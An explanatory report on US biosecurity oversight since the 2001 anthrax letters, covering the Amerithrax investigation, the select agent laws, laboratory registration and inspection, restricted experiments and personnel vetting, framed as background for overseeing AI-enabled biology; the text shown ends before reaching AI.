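# US biosecurity controls since the 2001 anthrax letters, and what they suggest about overseeing AI-enabled biology

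## The anthrax letters and the laws that followed

Biosecurity means preventing the theft and deliberate misuse of dangerous germs and toxins. In the United States, most of this work is done by the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP), which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture manage jointly. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin on the government's list of those that could severely threaten public, animal or plant health. The list includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, the smallpox virus and ricin. FSAP reports that the list has 63 entries and that 230 institutions were registered in 2024. Much of this system was created after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in autumn 2001, killing five people.

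Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as needlesticks, spills and infections that technicians carry home. It relies on many of the same doors and locks as biosecurity, but a laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), the standard federal manual for laboratories covers only biosafety, and much of its force comes from conditions attached to grants. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) covers both and is the only federal scheme in the field with enforceable legal penalties.

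FSAP is a form of targeted oversight, which applies rules and monitoring only to those who hold or seek a specified dangerous thing. For example, the FBI checks the records of a microbiologist who wants to work with anthrax, but not those of the microbiologist's neighbors. Pervasive oversight monitors the general population, or a whole kind of activity, whether or not anyone is suspected. Logging every household's web searches for signs of an interest in germs would be pervasive oversight.

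The United States chose targeted controls and has had them for more than two decades. Does that experience show that controls on a few holders are enough to prevent misuse? Would the same answer apply to AI-enabled biology, where the danger may be a model or a design on a computer rather than a vial in a freezer?

### The letters

The first two recovered letters were postmarked September 18, 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, and went to the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked October 9, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one other envelope probably reached American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, though nobody found it.

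The attacks involved perhaps five envelopes. At least 22 people developed anthrax, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the government's main public account of the case. Five of them died: Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media; Thomas Morris and Joseph Curseen, who worked at the Brentwood post office in Washington; Kathy Nguyen, a hospital employee in New York; and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old in Connecticut whose mail had probably picked up spores from other letters. Some 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. The Postal Service closed the Brentwood building for over two years and its Trenton, New Jersey, center for more than three. The cleanup of Capitol Hill alone cost $27 million.

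For more than two weeks nobody knew a crime had taken place. Doctors mistook early skin infections for spider bites and other minor complaints. The alarm was raised only when two American Media employees, who happened to enter the same Florida hospital with what looked like pneumonia, turned out to have inhaled anthrax.

### From foreign terrorists to an Army laboratory

The letters were dated September 11 and included the lines "Death to America" and "Allah is great," so investigators seriously considered whether Islamist terrorists had sent them. They also looked at governments with a past or present biological weapons program. Al-Qaeda was trying to set up such a program in 2001, but interviews and evidence collection on six continents turned up no link between the group and the letters.

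The strain of anthrax shifted suspicion toward a domestic source. Within a day of opening their joint investigation, the FBI and the Postal Inspection Service learned that the anthrax in two of the letters matched the anthrax in Stevens's blood. It was the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from nature only once, from a dead cow in Texas in 1981. The cow's bacteria went to the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which shared them with other researchers. The Department of Justice counted only 15 American and three foreign laboratories that held Ames before the attacks. The attacker had almost certainly obtained it, directly or indirectly, from one of them.

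Investigators had to compile that list of 18 themselves, because in the autumn of 2001 the US government could not say with confidence who in the country had anthrax. CDC could name the laboratories registered to work with it, but investigators could not be sure its list was complete. They used records of every transfer of anthrax between 1997 and 2001, interviews, published papers, and inventories subpoenaed from more than 100 high-containment laboratories.

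Agents in the same investigation ran both a narrow search and a wide one. For the narrow search, they used access records to identify, with reasonable certainty, everyone who had been able to enter the rooms where the 18 laboratories kept Ames. For the wide search, they gathered the web logs of everyone who had looked up the contact pages of NBC, the *New York Post*, the Senate and several other sites in the 90 days before mid-October. These logs held 10.4 million records and 234,827 separate internet addresses. Two addresses fitted the pattern, and both belonged to automated programs that index the web. This comparison is weak evidence because it comes from one case, and the narrow search worked better because the strain happened to be rare. The access records would have helped far less if the attacker had used a germ that anyone could find in the wild.

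Even a narrow search affected innocent people. Agents made preliminary inquiries into 1,040 people and investigated more than 400 in depth. One of them, the former USAMRIID researcher Steven Hatfill, became publicly known as a person of interest in August 2002. The FBI later cleared him completely.

Genetic testing narrowed the search further. When technicians grew the spores from the letters, a few colonies looked different from the rest, and scientists traced the differences to mutations. The FBI then collected 1,070 samples of Ames, covering every culture it had identified, and tested them for four of those mutations. Eight samples had all four. Seven came from USAMRIID, as the National Academies' *Appendix C* records, and one from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor that had received material from USAMRIID. Investigators traced all eight to a single flask, labeled RMR-1029,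 in the care of Bruce Ivins, a senior anthrax researcher at the Army laboratory.

The Department of Justice built a circumstantial case around the flask. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, had not kept such hours before, and had no good explanation for them. The anthrax vaccine program Ivins had worked on for more than 20 years had looked likely to fail, and the attacks revived it. Ivins had also sent the FBI questionable samples from the flask and had a history of serious mental illness. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment. The department closed the case on February 19, 2010, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, but the evidence was never tested in court.

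### How firm is the attribution?

The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its science. The resulting *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) accepted that the letters contained the Ames strain and that nobody had genetically engineered it. It found that the genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask RMR-1029 but "did not definitively demonstrate such a relationship," and that the Justice Department had overstated the link. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. The review also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the attacker had needed. The case against Ivins relied on both, citing his late nights in the lab and claiming that very few people could have done the work.

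A second review cast further doubt on the genetic evidence. *Anthrax* (2014), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found that the FBI's four contractors had each developed their tests differently and that the FBI had given no measures of uncertainty for the results. One test missed the mutation 43 percent of the time, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. Such misses are a problem for the FBI because samples from other places could have carried all four mutations without showing up among the eight. An FBI team had recommended experiments in 2007 to find out whether the mutations were unique to the flask, but nobody ran them, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*.

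Two 2002 security reviews of Fort Detrick, one by Sandia National Laboratories and one by Army auditors, bear on who could have reached the flask. Gordon and Engelberg (2011) described them in *Secret Reports* after the government had kept them from the public for nine years. Security was so loose that any researcher, aide or temporary worker could have walked out with a few drops of anthrax. One personnel database omitted 213 of USAMRIID's employees and still listed 80 who had left. The Sandia team added that even perfect records would do little to expose a small theft, because a dishonest worker can grow more of the germ to replace what is missing. A Justice Department spokesman told Gordon and Engelberg that the FBI had thoroughly investigated everyone with theoretical access. The bureau had ruled out as many as 419 people, but such eliminations depend on accurate records of who went where.

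Neither review body took a position on Ivins's guilt, and the case against him looks plausible but unproven. The doubts concern who did it, and they do much less to weaken the finding that the anthrax came from a laboratory. The only evidence pointing abroad is weak. Late in its work, the National Research Council learned of inconsistent traces of Ames DNA, with no living bacteria, at an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax program, and it asked for a fuller review. Even if those traces were genuine, someone would have had to get a laboratory strain to that site. The laboratory origin is the finding that matters for designing controls, and it is also the best supported.

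### What each law added

The first US controls on select agents predate the anthrax letters. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered plague bacteria by mail from the American Type Culture Collection, a large commercial supplier in Maryland. Harris used someone else's credentials, and the order went through. It was discovered only because he called a few days later to ask where the shipment was and the employee who answered became suspicious, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Renegade microbiologists worry federal agents*. Federal agents arrived the day after the bacteria were delivered.

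Prosecutors had little to charge Harris with. According to the Federal Select Agent Program (2023), laboratories and individuals who shipped human pathogens within the country did not have to register at that time, and no federal rule required them to report a transfer. Harris pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud for lying on the order and got 18 months' probation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supremacist Pleads Guilty In Plague Case*.

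Congress responded with section 511 of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of April 1996, which it passed mainly in response to the Oklahoma City bombing. The section told the Department of Health and Human Services to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. The resulting rule took effect on April 15, 1997, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism*. From then on, facilities that sent or received a select agent had to register and meet safety standards. This closed the gap that Harris had used but left a bigger one, because a laboratory that already had anthrax did not have to register if it neither sent nor received any. That is why the FBI could not rely on CDC's list four years later, although the transfer records created under the rule turned out to be among the bureau's best leads.

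After the letters, Congress passed two laws in eight months. The first, the USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001, barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents. These are people with a status listed in the law, such as certain criminal convictions, and they face up to ten years in prison for a violation, according to a 2019 House report. The act also made it a crime for anyone to have a biological agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose, according to *USA Patriot Act*, a summary by the National Institutes of Health. But the ban on restricted persons did not give the government a record of who held which agents, and a laboratory with no such people on its staff could still keep anthrax without telling anyone.

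The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) extended regulation to possession itself. Every institution that held a select agent now had to register, whether or not it ever shipped one. The Department of Agriculture received matching powers over agents that threaten animals and plants. The Act made the Attorney General responsible for checking people and institutions, and he delegated the job to the FBI. Individuals must pass a records search, called a security risk assessment, before getting access. In the same year, Congress made it a crime for anyone, restricted or not, to possess a select agent without registration. If Harris had received the same package in 2004, he could have been prosecuted for possessing the vial alone.

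The new regulations took effect in February 2003. They were based on what people knew in 2001 and 2002, and the official suspicion of Ivins did not become public until 2008. The system was therefore good at keeping out strangers and people with criminal records, and at finding out which agents each laboratory held, but it gave much less protection against a respected scientist with a legitimate reason to be in the laboratory.

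President George W. Bush ordered a review of laboratory security in January 2009, less than six months after Ivins's death. The more consequential step was the White House's *Executive Order 13546* (2010), which President Barack Obama signed that July. The White House fact sheet *Executive Order on Optimizing the Security of Biological Select Agents and Toxins* gave two reasons for the order. The first was the finding that the attacker "likely was a United States Government researcher," a more careful wording than the Justice Department's. The second was the growth since 2001 in facilities and money for work on select agents. The country had responded to an attack that probably came from inside a laboratory by expanding laboratory work on the same germs, which increased the number of insiders who could pose a threat.

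The order also responded to concerns that the cost and complexity of departments' separate, overlapping inspections and security rules could discourage legitimate research, according to the text CustomsMobile reproduces in its notes to the statute. It therefore called for stricter rules on a few agents and possibly a shorter list overall. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture were to choose a top tier of agents, propose security standards for it within 15 months and issue final rules within 27. They published the proposed and final rules within a few days of the deadlines.

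CDC published the final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), on October 5, 2012, alongside a parallel rule from the Department of Agriculture. It placed 11 agents and toxins, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, in Tier 1, the subset with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. Institutions that hold a Tier 1 agent must meet stricter physical security standards. Before giving anyone access, they must also conduct a suitability assessment, the employer's own judgment of whether the person can be trusted, and they must keep monitoring that person for as long as the access lasts. The monitoring requirement is the one most plainly aimed at someone in Ivins's position, who has already passed every check required for access.

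The rule also removed or excluded 13 agents and added three, including the virus that causes SARS. When CDC first proposed listing that virus in 2009, all ten comments it received opposed the idea, and the commenters warned that the burden would drive expert researchers away from important work. In a later round, three commenters supported the listing, and CDC agreed with them, citing the severity of the disease and the lack of any vaccine or proven treatment. Up to 38 unregistered institutions then had to register, hand over their stocks or destroy them.

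Throughout these changes, from 1997 to 2012, the rules continued to cover physical materials (organisms, toxins, and genetic material that can itself give rise to an infectious virus) and the rooms and people around them. Research outside the list falls mostly under guidance and grant conditions, which generally do not apply to privately funded work. In 2024, the Congressional Research Service gave Congress options that included extending federal oversight to some of that private work and assessing how the convergence of AI and the life sciences might change the risks.

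## Registering and inspecting laboratories

Since 2003, a laboratory has needed federal registration even to store a select agent. A state university that holds no select agents must therefore become a registered entity before one of its microbiologists can test a vaccine against fully virulent anthrax. A registered entity is an institution that the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) has licensed to hold specific agents in specific rooms.

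### From application to certificate

The university starts by appointing a responsible official, who answers to the government for its compliance. The official must have enough authority to act on the university's behalf. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, a guide to grading violations that was online in 2020, treats giving the official too little authority as a serious violation.

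The official then completes the application. The form covers the facility, the agents, the people who will have access to them, and what work they will do and where, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for 2024. Approval covers only what is on the form, so the official must apply for an amendment if the microbiologist later wants to use the room next door or start work on plague. The program approved 960 amendments in 2024, and 551 of them changed the description of existing work.

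Anthrax infects livestock as well as people, so CDC and the Department of Agriculture both regulate it, and the university can choose either as its lead agency (its main contact). It would have no choice if it wanted only Ebola virus, which CDC alone regulates, or only foot-and-mouth disease virus, which the Department of Agriculture alone regulates. At the end of 2024, CDC was the lead agency for 193 institutions and the Department of Agriculture for 37.

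The university also has to write three plans. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of FSAP for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes a security plan against theft, loss and unauthorized access, a biosafety plan to keep staff from becoming infected, and an incident response plan for when something goes wrong. The security plan must be based on a risk assessment of the site. It covers things such as inventory control, staff training and procedures for visiting cleaners and repair crews, according to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper on de-risking select agents. The university must work out the incident response plan with local emergency services.

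For the biosafety plan, the university itself chooses one of four containment levels after assessing the organism and the planned experiments, according to the Congressional Research Service. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled. In 2024, 77 percent of registered institutions had level 3 laboratories, and only eight institutions had laboratories at level 4, the highest.

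Everyone who will handle the anthrax must also pass the FBI's records check. Inspectors then visit to compare the laboratory with the application, and FSAP issues a certificate only once the university has met every requirement. This can take years. Twelve of the 15 applications under review in 2024 had arrived in earlier years, two of them as far back as 2019. FSAP approved seven of the 15, including one from 2019, and the other 2019 applicant withdrew. Former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some laboratories never complete the process.

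### Stocks, shipments and inspections

With its certificate, the university can acquire the bacteria, but FSAP must approve each transfer beforehand, and the recipient must be registered. If this rule had existed in 1995, a federal official would have had to review the request before the American Type Culture Collection could ship plague to Larry Wayne Harris.

The sender of a select agent does not always need to be registered. The Federal Select Agent Program approved 231 transfers in 2024, and 75 of them came from unregistered senders. Of those 75, 53 were imports and 22 involved agents found in diagnostic specimens. Laboratories cancelled 47 of the 231 approved transfers before shipping anything. The number of approved transfers has halved since 2015, when it was 463.

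Once the bacteria arrive, the university must keep an inventory that includes each stock's strain, source and date of acquisition. It must do a complete audit whenever a principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a project, leaves. It also records visitors to the registered rooms and their escorts. These records help people notice a missing vial but do little against the small thefts that the Sandia team warned about at Fort Detrick.

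FSAP keeps a national database of registered institutions, their locations, the agents they are registered for and the people with access to those agents. The FBI had no records as complete as these in autumn 2001.

Inspectors may come with or without warning. They did 196 inspections in 2024, of which CDC did 119 alone, the Department of Agriculture did 24 alone, and the two did 53 together. Most (141) were "verification" visits, which focus on the parts of a laboratory where problems are most likely and often check whether it has fixed earlier problems. Another 24 were for renewals, and only five were for new applicants. The university must also inspect itself every year.

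The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025 but has not published a count of that year's inspections. It issued 88 percent of the reports within its target of 30 business days, after meeting the target every time in the three previous years. A lapse in federal funding restricted its work for 43 days in October and November and accounted for 19 of the 20 late reports. Seven of the 164 reports concerned inspections from 2024, and reports on 12 inspections from December 2025 were still pending at the end of the year. If each inspection produced one report, inspectors made about 169 visits in 2025, roughly a seventh fewer than the year before. Two inspections in the 2025 figures found problems urgent enough for an immediate order.

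The full annual report for 2025 would give the definitive number. In July 2026, the newest report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* was for 2024. This fits the usual schedule, since the last six annual reports all came out between September and November of the following year.

The university must normally renew its registration at least every three years, and a renewal inspection covers every registered laboratory and document. If it no longer wants to work with anthrax, it can withdraw, but it must prove that it has destroyed its stocks or transferred them to another registered institution. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions withdrew, and the number registered fell from 291 to 230. The three that withdrew in 2024 told FSAP that they no longer needed select agents.

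Universities are the largest group of registered institutions, at 36 percent. State and local government laboratories account for 29 percent, companies for 17 percent, federal laboratories for 13 percent and private nonprofits for the rest. Some of these institutions are public health laboratories that do little or no research but have to identify dangerous germs in samples from patients.

### How an agent gets on or off the list

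These duties apply only to germs and toxins on the list. When deciding what to list, the Secretary of Health and Human Services must consider, under the Bioterrorism Act, how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, how it reaches people, and whether drugs and vaccines work against it. The secretary may add other criteria, including the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. The Secretary of Agriculture makes a similar judgment about animals and plants.

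The law requires the departments to review and republish the list every two years (Department of Agriculture, Federal Register, 2024), but changes can take much longer. The latest set took effect on January 16, 2025, after proposals in 2020 and 2024, according to *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* from the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP). The departments removed five agents, cutting the list from 68 entries to 63. Three were species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect livestock and sometimes people. The others were African horse sickness virus and a mildew that attacks maize. APHIS (2024), the agency that runs the Department of Agriculture's half of FSAP, said that removing regulatory barriers would "greatly advance research on vaccines and diagnostics."

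These removals will make future figures harder to compare with past ones. The three *Brucella* species were the agents most often registered with CDC in 2024, and they accounted for 240 of the 1,391 reports CDC received that year of a select agent found in a specimen. Both registrations and reports may therefore fall in 2025 even if no laboratory has changed how it works.

The same review also tightened some controls by moving Nipah virus, which can kill people and has no licensed vaccine, into Tier 1. The Department of Health and Human Services had proposed removing the bacteria that produce botulinum toxin from Tier 1, but kept them there after public comments and further deliberation. It also decided against adding rodent-borne hantaviruses in the final rule, which CDC (2024) published that December.

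Tier 1 now has 15 entries. Anthrax is one of them, so the imagined university has to do more than the basic rules require. *Trimming tiers* lists the main additions:

- There must be at least three security barriers around the agent, and one of them must have monitoring that detects any attempt to get past it.
- Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they do.
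- As part of the continuing suitability assessments, staff must report changes in themselves or their colleagues that might affect their work with the agent.

Tier 1 is a small part of the list, but 119 institutions (52 percent) were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent in 2024. The university could avoid the extra Tier 1 rules if its microbiologist could use the Pasteur strain, a weakened form of anthrax that is on the list but outside Tier 1.

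Clinical and diagnostic laboratories may identify a select agent without being registered, because a hospital laboratory cannot know in advance that a blood sample will contain plague. They must then notify FSAP and either register, destroy the sample or transfer it to an institution registered for that agent. The program received 1,484 notifications in 2024 from registered and unregistered laboratories together. Unregistered laboratories sent 23 percent of the notifications to CDC and 44 percent of those to the Department of Agriculture.

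A scientist may hold a small amount of a listed toxin without registering, but anyone who transfers it must take care over who receives it. The January 2025 changes doubled the exempt amount for conotoxins, which come from cone snail venom.

Anyone can also ask FSAP to exclude a weakened strain or a less potent form of a toxin. If the program agrees, it posts the decision on its website so that other laboratories can use the same material. The Department of Agriculture received one new request in 2024, for a modified African swine fever virus, and refused it.

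Registration also depends on laboratories knowing what they have, and a vial left behind by a retired scientist can sit in a freezer for decades. In January 2024 APHIS proposed requiring laboratories to report such discoveries, but the final rule that December dealt only with the list of regulated agents. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) describes a notice of September 8, 2026, in which CDC asked for comments on a standard form for reporting discoveries of unregistered agents. The form would make reporting easier, but it would not make laboratories search for forgotten samples.

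### Experiments that need approval first

Even a registered laboratory needs separate permission for three kinds of "restricted experiment." The first is giving a select agent resistance to a drug or chemical when that could make the disease harder to control. The second is making DNA that codes for the most lethal toxins on the list, currently only botulinum toxin. The third, which the government added in late 2021, is combining the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak with the one that causes COVID-19.

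A laboratory that wants CDC's permission has to explain why it wants to do the experiment, how it will contain the work and whether a safer alternative exists. The head of CDC's select agent division makes the decision. A committee of government experts advises on requests that raise new questions, and the division head can follow precedent on those that resemble earlier cases. Approval covers one institution and one principal investigator, so a colleague elsewhere who plans the same work has to apply separately.

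*Review of Restricted Experiment Requests, Division of Select Agents and Toxins* (Smith, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2023) covers the 113 requests that CDC reviewed from 2014 to 2021. Of these, 93 did not need approval because the experiment fell outside the definition of a restricted experiment. Laboratories were evidently asking as a precaution. CDC allowed 12 of the other 20 and refused eight. Those 20 requests came from only nine institutions, seven academic and two federal.

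Eleven of the 12 approved experiments involved DNA for botulinum toxin. The twelfth studied mpox virus that had become resistant to an experimental antiviral drug, and CDC judged that the benefit of testing a treatment outweighed the risk. CDC attached conditions to its approvals, such as destroying the research strains after a study. It refused eight experiments, all involving drug resistance that could have made a disease harder to control. It concluded that an accidental release would be so serious that the knowledge was not worth the risk, even under the strictest safety and security conditions.

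A refusal rate of 40 percent suggests that CDC was willing to say no, although 20 cases are few, and Smith and the three colleagues who wrote the study all worked for the division that made the decisions. Requests fell about fivefold over the period, and Smith and colleagues think laboratories may have learned which experiments need review. They also found no violations between 2014 and 2021, compared with four that CDC had referred for penalties between 2003 and 2013. But the system relies on laboratories to ask for approval, so the count would miss any experiment that nobody mentioned and no inspector noticed.

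More recent numbers are tiny. In 2024 FSAP received two requests that met the definition, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

### From a warning to prosecution

When inspectors find a violation, FSAP grades it as low, moderate or serious. At the imagined university, a copying error in the anthrax inventory would be low. A false ceiling that an intruder could get through without special tools would be moderate. Anthrax in an unregistered room would be serious, as would an inventory too inaccurate to show whether anything was missing. The program's 2020 guide sets out the possible consequences of a violation.

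| Measure | When FSAP uses it | What happens to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Any violation | It must fix the problem |
| Increased monitoring | Certain violations, or a history of repeated ones | It may face extra inspections |
| Corrective action plan | Several violations that point to a wider failure | It can agree to a timetable instead of fixing everything within 30 days |
| Immediate action | A danger that stopping or changing one activity would remove | It must halt or change that activity, which may mean closing a room or stopping one scientist's work |
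| Suspension | An imminent danger to health, agriculture or security | All work with select agents stops, but it may keep its stocks in secure storage |
| Revocation | The institution cannot or will not comply and poses a threat, or cannot keep its stocks secure even in storage | It loses its registration |

FSAP refers cases to other offices for possible fines and does not impose fines itself. CDC sends its cases to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, and the Department of Agriculture's side sends its cases to investigators at APHIS. Every suspension leads to a referral. The Bioterrorism Act set the maximum civil penalty at $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an institution, and the government has since raised both for inflation. Suspected crimes go to the FBI. Someone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration faces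 up to five years in prison, half the maximum for a restricted person who possesses one.

The Federal Select Agent Program handles most cases without suspending or revoking a registration, and in 2024 it did neither. Two institutions were working through corrective action plans that year, and the program referred one to investigators at the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service over its inventory and records.

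### Checklists and case-by-case judgment

Regulators can decide what to control in two ways. Under checklist rules, they list dangerous items and precautions in advance, and everyone who holds a listed item takes the same precautions. Under risk-based rules, someone assesses the danger of each project and chooses precautions to match. Anderson-Samways and Acharya classify FSAP as mainly a checklist system and think it has done good overall. They relied on published work and interviews with three former CDC officials, who had spent years with the program and may have been inclined to think well of it.

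A checklist works best when people already understand the hazard and know how to contain it. The danger of anthrax, for example, is well established. With a checklist, a university can learn the requirements before it spends money on a laboratory, and inspectors need less specialist knowledge to judge whether it has complied. Checklists also help experts remember the steps in a complicated task.

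It is less clear whether checklists make cheating easier. Precise requirements leave a laboratory less room to dispute their meaning, but a laboratory that knows what inspectors will check can tidy up those things and neglect others. Unannounced inspections reduce that problem.

The main weakness of a checklist like FSAP's is that an engineered germ that matches nothing on it can fall outside the program, however dangerous the germ is. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a 2026 paper on biosecurity law, reports that the list covers some genetic material, but only whole genomes.

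Canada combines the two approaches. It sets especially strict rules for a list of known pathogens, but it also requires a license for other potentially dangerous pathogen research, including work on new engineered organisms. Applicants must assess the risks of their own projects and plan how to control them, from the design of the research to the use of its results. Anderson-Samways and Acharya think this system handles uncertain dangers better than the American one, though it is still far from perfect.

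Several proposals would have moved FSAP in that direction, but none has taken effect. Anderson-Samways and Acharya could not establish why. They suggest that CDC's inspectors may lack the expertise to assess such risks, or that the agency may fear blame if it approves something that goes wrong. The risks are also hard to assess because even well-informed experts disagree about how dangerous a pathogen that does not yet exist would be.

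The two countries do differ, but "checklist" describes only part of FSAP. The list determines who has to register. The university then bases its security plan on the risks at its site and chooses a biosafety level for its experiments, and CDC reviews restricted experiments one at a time. CDC could do this partly because narrow definitions limited requests to 113 in eight years. If every potentially dangerous project in the country needed the same review, the government would need many more experts, and they would face more cases on which experts disagree.

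## Vetting the people who handle dangerous agents

The United States vets people partly by checklist and partly by judgment, much as it regulates laboratories. The FBI checks everyone who wants access to a select agent against a fixed list of disqualifying facts. For Tier 1 agents, the employer must also decide whether it trusts the person. A microbiologist who wants to work with fully virulent anthrax must therefore satisfy both the FBI and the university, while a colleague who studies a listed crop disease needs only the FBI's check.

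### The FBI's records check

The FBI conducts the security risk assessment. The applicant fills in a form and gives fingerprints, and the bureau searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person. The assessment doesn't include interviews with the applicant's neighbors or former bosses. FSAP then grants or refuses access.

The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) lists the grounds for refusal. The USA PATRIOT Act bars anyone who:

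- is under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, or has a conviction for one
- is a fugitive from justice
- unlawfully uses a controlled substance
- is in the country illegally
- is a citizen of a country that has repeatedly supported international terrorism, unless the person is a permanent US resident
- is someone whom an authority has formally ruled mentally unfit or committed to a mental institution
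- received a dishonorable discharge from the armed forces

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 added three grounds for denying a person access to dangerous agents that require only reasonable suspicion by a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency. The agency must suspect the person of committing a federal crime of terrorism, being knowingly involved with a group that engages in terrorism or intentional violence, or acting as an agent of a foreign power.

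The ban on people with convictions depends on the sentence a crime could carry, and the crime need not involve violence or biology. Larry Wayne Harris got only probation for wire fraud over his plague order, but the conviction would still bar him today because the crime carries a possible sentence of several years.

The mental health ban is narrower than many scientists feared. At public meetings in 2008 and 2009, researchers worried that a history of depression could end their careers. The National Research Council explained that the ban does not cover people with depression or bipolar disorder as such, people who seek treatment voluntarily, or people who once checked themselves into a hospital. It urged FSAP to say so on the form.

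The council's committee judged the FBI's databases adequate and comparable to those used for most other federal screening. But the FBI does not review applicants' finances, although such a review is standard for a federal security clearance, and the committee called this an obvious omission. The check also does not include a drug test. The FBI learns of drug use from convictions and from the applicant's answer to a question on the form. The committee found too little evidence that testing would reduce the threat from insiders, but thought the government could consider it for people who handle the most dangerous agents.

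An approval lasts up to three years, down from five before the 2012 rule, and then the FBI repeats the search. Anyone FSAP refuses can appeal in writing. In 2009 an appeal could correct a factual error, such as a record that belonged to someone else, but officials could not consider the circumstances of an old offense. The National Research Council recommended allowing them to do so.

Refusals are rare. By the time of the council's report, the government had processed 31,349 applications and refused 192 of them, or 0.6 percent. Fifty-eight people appealed and 22 won. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program counted 8,902 active assessments and denied access to 18 people. The active assessments had built up over about three years, so only some of them were decided in 2024. If roughly a third were, the refusal rate was again about 0.6 percent.

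### The employer's judgment

The FBI's search finds only what somebody has already recorded. If a technician with access to anthrax started drinking heavily, arguing with colleagues and skipping inventory counts, none of this would appear in a federal database, and the FBI might not check the technician again for three years.

The suitability assessment is meant for cases like this. The institution must have written procedures for the assessment and train staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. The responsible official must also coordinate with the laboratory's safety and security staff. At the imagined university, a colleague who noticed the technician's drinking would have to report it, and the official could withdraw the technician's access while investigating.

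The government requires this process but largely lets the employer set the standard. A university might interview applicants, call their references and verify their degrees. It can also choose whether to run a credit check. Two universities could reach opposite decisions about the same person without either breaking the rules.

This flexibility lets managers use what they know about a person, but it also makes the assessments hard to evaluate. The Federal Select Agent Program's key statistics for 2024 include the 18 denials that followed FBI checks but no count of people whom employers turned away. The program also shared 14 security-related matters with the FBI that year but did not specify how many arose from a report about a colleague. Peer reporting can also miss problems, because people may hesitate to endanger a friend's career over a bad month and may hide their own problems if they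 expect to lose their jobs.

### The Army's stricter program

The Army goes further in its own laboratories. Its biological surety program borrows from the rules for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. Surety programs combine physical security, safety and inventory control with a formal check on people, known as a personnel reliability program. According to the NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), such a program may include a background investigation, a security clearance, medical and psychological examinations, polygraphs, drug and alcohol screening, credit checks and continuing monitoring. (The NSABB, or National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, is a panel that advises the federal government.)

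The Army's 2008 biological surety regulation used many of these, and the table compares it with the two checks that apply to civilian laboratories.

| | FBI security risk assessment | Employer's suitability assessment | Army biological surety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who goes through it | Everyone with access to a select agent | People with access to a Tier 1 agent | Army laboratory staff with access to select agents |
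| Who decides | FSAP, on the FBI's findings | The employer | An Army official with the job of certifying staff |
| What they look at | Government records | Mostly the employer's choice | A background investigation, medical and personnel files, an interview and a drug test |
| What happens later | A new search within three years | Self-reporting, peer reporting and monitoring | Continuing evaluation, with suspension or removal if doubts arise |

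Civilian and Army vetting differ most in access to medical files. A civilian employer may never learn that an employee is seeing a psychiatrist, while the Army's certifying official expects to hear about any condition that could affect reliability.

Some civilian laboratories have adopted parts of this model. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs its own program. NIH's *Biological Surety Program* describes a medical evaluation that includes a behavioral health screening. It applies to researchers who enter high-containment laboratories and to maintenance workers, safety officers, emergency crews and some administrators.

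### Would today's rules have stopped Ivins?

Bruce Ivins had access to anthrax for decades despite serious and partly documented psychiatric problems, so his history is a useful test of vetting even though the case against him remains unproven.

After Ivins died, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his sealed medical records with a federal court's permission. It reported that he had seen a psychiatrist before the Army hired him in 1980. He later disclosed psychiatric treatment and possible symptoms of mental illness on Army forms. The panel concluded that his records contained enough to disqualify him, and that the people responsible for his clearance could have obtained this information before 2001 if they had pursued it.

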